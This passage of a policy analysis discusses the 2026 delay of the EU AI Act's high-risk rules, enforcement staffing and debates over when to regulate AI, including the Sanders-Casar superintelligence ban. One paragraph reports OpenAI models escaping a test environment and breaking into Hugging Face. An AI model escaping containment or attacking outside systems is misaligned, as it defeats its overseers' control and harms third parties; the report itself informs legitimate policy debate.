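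Legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component". A function that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer makes a product high-risk, as long as a failure would not endanger anyone.

The delay could leave some AI systems permanently exempt from the high-risk rules. The rules apply to a system already on the market when they take effect only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 may therefore keep selling it unchanged without ever complying. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The 2024 Act had the same exemption, but the new law extends it to products released during the sixteen-month delay.

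Parliament and the governments rejected some of the Commission's ideas, including its plan to abolish a registration duty. A company that judges its own system to be outside the high-risk category, despite its listed use, must still enter it in a public register. Without this duty, it would have been hard for outsiders to learn that a company had exempted itself. *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet*, an article on the Swiss data law site datenrecht.ch, describes the relief beyond the delay as more limited than expected.

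### Breadth, late standards or lobbying

The official reason for the delay was that companies had no settled way to comply. The Act sets broad requirements, such as adequate accuracy and human oversight, and leaves European standards bodies to turn them into technical standards that a manufacturer can test against. Those standards were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise companies. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact was, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

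What happened to the two sets of duties supports the legislators who blamed the timetable, though they had an obvious interest in not blaming the law they had written. The letter of July 2025 asked for a delay to both sets. The duties for general-purpose models began on time, a few weeks after their code of practice appeared, while the duties for high-risk systems, whose standards had not appeared, were delayed. If lobbying alone had decided the delays, the developers of general-purpose models, who include some of the richest companies in the world, should have got theirs first.

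The weaker duty to train staff and the paperwork exemption for larger companies, however, look more like results of the general campaign for simpler rules, since late standards were no reason for either change. Businesses got less than they asked for, but they got a sixteen-month delay to the part of the Act that most of the signatories cared about.

The Act's breadth brought banks, airlines and manufacturers into the coalition for delay. It probably also made the standards harder to write, since they had to work for both exam software and medical devices. According to the new law, the old definition of a safety component risked classifying systems as high-risk "beyond what is justified". Patrick Van Eecke, a lawyer at Cooley who advises companies on the Act, called it "a messy piece of legislation" in Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

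Washington's influence is harder to find in the text of the amendments. Legislators left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged, and those duties fall mostly on American developers. Most of the relief went to the makers and users of high-risk systems, many of them European. If American pressure worked, the effect is more likely to show in how firmly the Commission enforces the Act than in the amendments.

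### The case that this was deregulation

Digital rights groups, including the European network EDRi, opposed the Commission's package as a rollback of protections presented as simplification. Skiotytė's *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the Parliament, helps in judging this objection because it distinguishes administrative simplification from changes to the safeguards themselves. A single set of standards that satisfies both the AI Act and existing product laws is simplification, because the product has to be just as safe. Letting companies sell hiring tools for another sixteen months without the required checks removes protection from the people those tools assess, even if it also simplifies everyone's paperwork.

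By that test, the critics are right about the delay and the weaker training duty. Their case is weaker on machinery, because the Commission must write equivalent requirements into another law by August 2028. The new bans on sexual deepfakes make the Act stricter. *Structural Challenges of EU Digital Legislation and Targeted Simplification*, a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, supported making the EU's digital laws clearer and more consistent without lowering their standard of protection.

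A further delay would considerably strengthen the critics' case. The new law requires the Commission to have guidance and other help for companies ready on time, but the original timetable also depended on standards being ready on time.

### Whether the backlash reached frontier rules

The simplification left the duties on the most powerful models unchanged. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 by inspecting models, restricting their sale and fining developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. No American state can block a model under its frontier law. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

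The office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, put the new team at 38. The shortage may not result from the backlash, because the Commission competes for AI specialists with companies that can pay much more. Still, according to Uuk's summary, the *New York Times* found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act and that tight budgets had hampered enforcement. It also found that the Commission had not decided whether to tighten regulation, because of the possible economic cost if other countries did not follow. That hesitation may be the most important harm to frontier safety, though it comes as much from fear of falling behind as from anything in the Act.

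In July 2026, days before the new powers began, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. This first serious incident exposed a gap in the Act, which generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could have acted. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The gap dates from 2024, so the simplification did not create it, but legislators were amending the Act that summer and finished too early to fix it.

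Broad rules can also draw resources away from frontier safety without causing any backlash. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission must not use its enforcement resources only on cyberattacks and loss of control, because the Act also protects fundamental rights. Her reading of the law is fair, but it means that a small staff has to divide its attention between catastrophic risks and a long list of others. The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office more systems to supervise.

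### Whether other countries turned away

The EU hoped that its AI Act would spread abroad as the GDPR had, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Other governments may copy an EU law, or global companies may follow it everywhere because one set of practices is cheaper than several.

Few governments have copied the AI Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found that Peru had passed similar laws and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting comparable frameworks. South Korea has also passed a law with extra duties for "high-impact" AI. Canada's bill predated the EU's Act and died in January 2025 because the prime minister suspended Parliament during a political crisis, not because of the Act's troubles.

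Most governments never began to copy the Act. If those troubles had driven them away, they would be expected to have begun and then stopped in 2025 or 2026. They had little reason to hurry, since the high-risk rules had not taken effect and nobody knew how well they worked. The G20 principles against new AI regulators gave them another reason to hold back.

The Act's reputation has nevertheless suffered. Uuk reports the *New York Times*'s finding that a law once hailed as a blueprint has become a "cautionary tale". Before the EU had delayed anything, Republicans in the US House had used the spread of European-style rules as an argument for their 2025 moratorium on state laws. They objected to the Act because it was broad and European, so a smoother start would hardly have changed their minds.

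Companies have followed the Act more readily than governments have. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports research finding that nearly half the companies that mention the Act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it. Mentioning the Act takes little effort and does not prove that a company changed how it builds or uses AI. But developers of the most powerful models have more reason to change, because they sell largely the same models everywhere, and a safety test they run for the EU also covers the version they sell in the United States.

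Governments have been reluctant to copy the high-risk rules, but they are still cooperating on catastrophic risk. By October 2026 the EU and 20 other countries had backed a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety.

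## Whether the risk of backlash is a reason to wait

Someone who wants AI regulated may have to choose between backing a flawed bill that might pass this year and waiting for a better one that they think could pass later. They have to decide before anyone knows whether the flawed bill would pass, how much anger it would cause, or whether there will be time for another.

### A break-even test

Let *E* be the safety that the early rule would add if it passed, and *p* its chance of passing. Let *L* be what a later, better rule would add. The early attempt lowers the later rule's chance of passing by *q*, through backlash, and raises it by *r*, because supporters gain experience, allies and institutions. Trying early pays if

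*pE* > (*q* − *r*)*L*.

The right-hand side is the spillover cost, now expressed as a lost chance of passage. The later rule's original chance of passing does not appear in the formula, but it limits *q*, because a backlash can't reduce that chance below zero. Anyone who thinks the industry would defeat every binding rule anyway should therefore expect backlash to make little difference to whether the later rule passes.

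In an example with invented numbers, the early rule is worth 30 units of safety and has a 25 per cent chance of passing, so attempting it gains 7.5 units on average. If the later rule is worth 100 units, trying early is better than waiting as long as *q* exceeds *r* by less than 7.5 percentage points.

| Invented case | *q* | *r* | Chance of time for a later rule | Average gain | Average cost | Better choice |
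|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong backlash, little learned | 20 points | 5 points | 100% | 7.5 | 15 | Wait |
| Strong backlash, much learned | 20 points | 15 points | 100% | 7.5 | 5 | Try |
| Strong backlash, little learned, danger may come first | 20 points | 5 points | 40% | 7.5 | 6 | Try |
| Mild backlash, much learned | 10 points | 15 points | 100% | 7.5 | −5 | Try, even if the bill is sure to fail |

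Raising *r* by ten points reverses the answer, and nobody can estimate political odds that precisely. Timing matters just as much, because the right choice depends on when dangerous AI will arrive, as in Clark's dilemma. If a later rule has less than an even chance of arriving before then, trying early is the better choice even in the first case.

The formula also treats the bill as fixed, but its authors can redraft it. A narrower bill usually has a lower *E*, but it may have a better chance of passing and provoke less backlash.

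### Waiting for evidence

Dean Ball argued for waiting in the summer of 2024, while California was debating SB 1047, and his case did not depend on backlash. In Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay from his newsletter, he called the bill premature. If models turned out to be dangerous, he wrote, the evidence would allow a more precise law and would probably push the federal government, which he thought better suited to the task, into writing it. To believe that waiting would be disastrous, he argued, one has to believe all of the following:

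1. Models will jump from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody will control those models, because developers publish them or guard them badly, because open-weight developers quickly match them, or because a malicious group builds its own.
3. Governments will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the sudden jump believable, especially for cyberattacks, where the damage depends more on the target's value than on the attacker's skill, but he doubted the rest. He wrote that developers of closed models can watch for misuse and stop it, and that companies such as Meta would not knowingly publish something catastrophic. He also did not believe that governments would do nothing, given how quickly they had taken control of daily life in the pandemic.

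Events have partly supported his view. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and senior officials reacted within days. But the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and OpenAI was the kind of closed developer he had trusted to keep control. Eight months after Mythos Preview, Congress had still not passed the federal law that he expected evidence to produce. Waiting can fail because governments act slowly, even if they are not indifferent to the risk.

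The standard in Ball's list is also too high. Even a small chance of all three things happening could justify a cheap precaution if the catastrophe were large enough. He would answer that public policy is expensive, and that a law based on speculative risks sets a bad precedent for other new technologies.

### Taking the bill on offer

Peter Salib, a law professor who is sceptical of most AI regulation, thought Ball and others were making a systematic mistake. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), he defended New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature had just passed, and asked why people who say they want targeted rules against catastrophe keep opposing the ones legislators propose.

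Salib said that the critics' points applied to almost any law, not that they were wrong. Every law contains some vague terms, every regulator is short of staff, and any fine hurts a small company more than a large one. He thought SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were better on these points than the average AI bill. Both exempted developers that spent less than $100 million on training, let companies choose their own precautions, and barred private lawsuits. He argued that a critic who rejects such a bill and demands a better one should be able to describe the better bill and have some reason to expect it. He saw little description of a better bill and little reason to expect one.

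He was right that Congress would not act soon, and right that states might copy one another instead of each writing its own rules. But SB 53, a bill that Ball could accept, appeared within three months. It lacked the duty to take reasonable precautions, one of the two main provisions Salib had been defending. Whether SB 53 was the better bill depends on how valuable that duty was.

Salib's article doesn't discuss backlash, but its main lesson for the break-even test is that a later rule (*L*) should count for much less than its imagined value if nobody has drafted it and no legislature is considering it.

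### Transparency first, binding rules later

Amodei avoided choosing between acting and waiting by supporting a weaker kind of rule first. Describing in June 2026 how the problem had looked in 2023 and 2024, he said that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about a complicated industry, but that it is often hard to foresee what a technology will do until it is too late to manage the effects easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

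His evidence came partly from Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He wrote that when the company gave itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, unimportant items were likely to take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort while the list missed some of the biggest risks. Laws are harder to rewrite than a company's policy, so Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their tests and report incidents, in the hope that the information would help legislators write better rules later. Such a law has a low *E*, but it should provoke little backlash and produce useful knowledge.

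By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules. He proposed that outside testers examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model only because of those dangers, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism. He added that the most powerful systems might one day need controls more like those on nuclear materials, but he did not want to propose them before the evidence supported it.

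This is probably the most defensible way to wait, because it produces something in the meantime. The drawback was still delay, and Amodei worried that government action was now at least a year behind the technology. It is also unclear how much the laws contributed to his change of mind, since his main example was Mythos Preview, a danger that Anthropic itself had found and announced.

### What weak rules and early attempts achieve

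People in the AI safety movement disagree about how much weak rules help. One writer, who wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, thinks weak rules do little to prevent disaster directly. But published tests and protected whistleblowers make it more likely that the public will hear about frightening behaviour in time. A government that plans to restrict AI later also needs to know who can build it. However, campaigners could have spent the time they gave to weak rules on stronger ones, and a weak law may reduce the demand for stronger rules.

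The writer looked for evidence that weak laws lead to strong ones and found it inconclusive. The most rigorous work was a 1983 analysis by Beaman and colleagues of experiments on the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, and some experiments found the opposite effect. A legislature is also quite different from a person answering a request. The writer still supports weak bills, because endorsing one does little harm when no stronger bill is competing with it.

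An advocate whose group had drafted model legislation and lobbied Congress for it went further in 2025, arguing that delay does not reduce opposition at all because the same opponents would appear whenever anyone introduced a bill. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, most of whom would have had their jobs without any AI safety bill. The advocate also argued that people who warn of catastrophe for years without proposing a law will seem insincere, and that advocates learn politics mainly by practising it. On this view *q* is close to zero and *r* is not, so trying early is almost always worthwhile.

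The point about practice is convincing, since two of SB 1047's three sponsors came back the next year and won with SB 53. The claim about opposition goes too far, because many start-ups joined the fight against SB 1047 over particular clauses. The advocate concedes that campaigners could make AI safety look like one party's cause, and suggests that about four hours of training per person would solve the problem. That seems optimistic, because teaching lobbyists not to compare AI to global warming in a Republican's office can't stop a president from taking a position.

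### Objections to waiting

Waiting for a narrower, better-drafted bill can change the outcome even if most opponents still fight it, provided the bill wins over someone with a veto. Opponents fought SB 53, a narrow bill, but it won over Governor Newsom.

Waiting for evidence can also mean waiting for a disaster, and frightened governments write bad rules. Ball's own argument gives this some support. He wrote that when the federal government feels threatened, "it tends to lash out aggressively", which is a reason to expect it to write rules quickly but not carefully. The Commerce Department's short-lived ban on foreign users of Anthropic's newest models is a fair example.

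One answer is that legislators can draft a rule long before they pass it. When Governor Hochul wanted a milder text for New York, California had already written one. Alarm also doesn't always produce bad drafting. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, which followed the alarm over Mythos Preview, had serious faults but was hardly a panicked response. Just after a near miss may be the best time to legislate, because people are worried but still have time to think, though nobody can count on a near miss happening.

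A harder objection is that fear of backlash can justify delaying indefinitely. People can always imagine a better rule next year, and AI is changing so fast that next year's rule may be no easier to write. Those who favour waiting can answer this by saying beforehand what evidence would end the wait. If they can't describe any, their objection isn't really about timing. Amodei set a general condition, since he supported transparency until the risks became more definite and then asked for binding rules. Ball wanted a clearer demonstration of catastrophic potential but did not say exactly what would count.

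### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill far broader than SB 1047 has been before Congress since September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. They published the bill's text on 23 September. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, described the bill as a response to that summer's security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

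Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their plan, defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. (News reports on the full text speak only of exceeding human ability, so the sponsors may have narrowed this.) The bill would:

- permanently ban such systems;
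- ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, help design weapons of mass destruction or automate AI research;
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules;
- require developers to submit plans before they build an advanced system and get approval before they release it;
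- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

Critics call the bill overbroad mainly because of its list of precursor traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said in their press release that current models could already hack into computers and automate AI research. By the sponsors' account, then, the bill would outlaw models that people use now. It bans possessing and funding such systems as well as building them, and its criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations. Reason is a libertarian magazine that would dislike most AI regulation, but its reading of the bill seems fair, because a ban on systems that can deceive humans, taken literally, could cover nearly every capable chatbot.

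Some people who want strong regulation also objected to the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supported a new AI agency and was open to a temporary pause, but he called a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and thought it would leave the United States behind. He also thought the bill underestimated how hard it is to measure whether a system exceeds human ability. He preferred to let a company build more powerful systems once it had shown an independent authority that it could control them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

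The sponsors defend the bill by arguing that the danger is already here. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and that no other industry gets to regulate itself according to its own tolerance for risk. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. If current models are as dangerous as these supporters believe, the bill covers them deliberately and not through a drafting error. That level of danger would be a much stronger reason to restrict the models' developers than to imprison someone for merely possessing a model.

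Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. With *p* so low, the chance of passing can hardly justify proposing the bill. Under the break-even test, proposing it was worthwhile only if *r* exceeds *q*, meaning that it helps later bills more than it hurts them.

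There is some sign of harm. The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026) presented the bill as a socialist's excuse for more government control, and critics could easily describe milder bills the same way. But a conservative website's dislike of Sanders is not much evidence of spillover. It would be clearer evidence if a Republican had dropped a moderate bill and blamed the ban. Instead, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, put her name to the draft SAFE AI Act about ten weeks after Sanders and Casar published their text.

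Other moderate efforts also continued. Twelve days after the announcement, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The next day, members of both parties asked House leaders to act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). House leaders had not brought any of the summer's AI bills to the floor by then, but most of that delay predated the ban.

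The ban may even have helped, by making other strict proposals look moderate. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, though a radical proposal can also hurt more moderate ones. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. The SAFE AI Act contains a milder version, which would let CAISI require human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

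It is hard to credit the ban with much of this, though. The summer incidents that prompted Sanders and Casar also alarmed many others, and the Democrats' victory in November would have made strict bills more plausible even without Sanders's proposal. After three months, there is no good evidence that the ban has hurt moderate bills and only weak evidence that it has helped them. This assessment could change if Republicans who now support safety rules face attacks in 2028 for siding with Sanders.

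### Middle courses

Most legislators have options between a sweeping rule and no rule. They can limit what a rule covers, exempt small developers, schedule a review or look for support in both parties.

The best evidence for a narrow scope is that SB 53 became law and SB 1047 did not, though passing SB 53 required substantial concessions. Amodei's proposal suggests that a better way to narrow a bill is to cover only a few dangers but keep strong powers over them. Marcus's conditional rule would similarly keep a high standard without a permanent ban. No legislature has yet tested either approach, so their political advantage is a guess.

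Thresholds exempt companies that pose little risk. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 set duties that varied with a developer's size, and one of its Republican sponsors, Scott Franklin, said that it covered only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Thresholds seem to be better at limiting which companies a law covers than at reducing opposition to it, since many start-ups opposed SB 1047 even though its cost threshold exempted almost all of them. Fixed thresholds also become outdated, so a law needs to let officials update them.

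When lawmakers are uncertain about a rule, it is probably safer to keep it in force and require an agency to review it than to set a date on which it expires. An expiry date gives the rule's opponents a scheduled chance to end it. The FTC's opponents used the temporary renewals of its funding in this way. Colorado's repeated delays had a similar effect, because they gave critics two more legislative sessions in which to replace the Act. Expiry dates make more sense for limits on regulation. The June 2026 draft would have ended its override of state laws after three years, so Congress would have had to act again to extend it.

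Bipartisan support is the protection against backlash with the best evidence, since research that Patashnik cites found that Congress repeals laws less often when both parties backed them. Winning that support can require large concessions. The original FRONTIER Act had it but would also have barred states from imposing new safety duties, and Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's version, which lacks that bar. The Illinois House voted unanimously for audits with smaller concessions, perhaps because the state acted after Mythos Preview had alarmed both parties and before the bill had become identified with either one.
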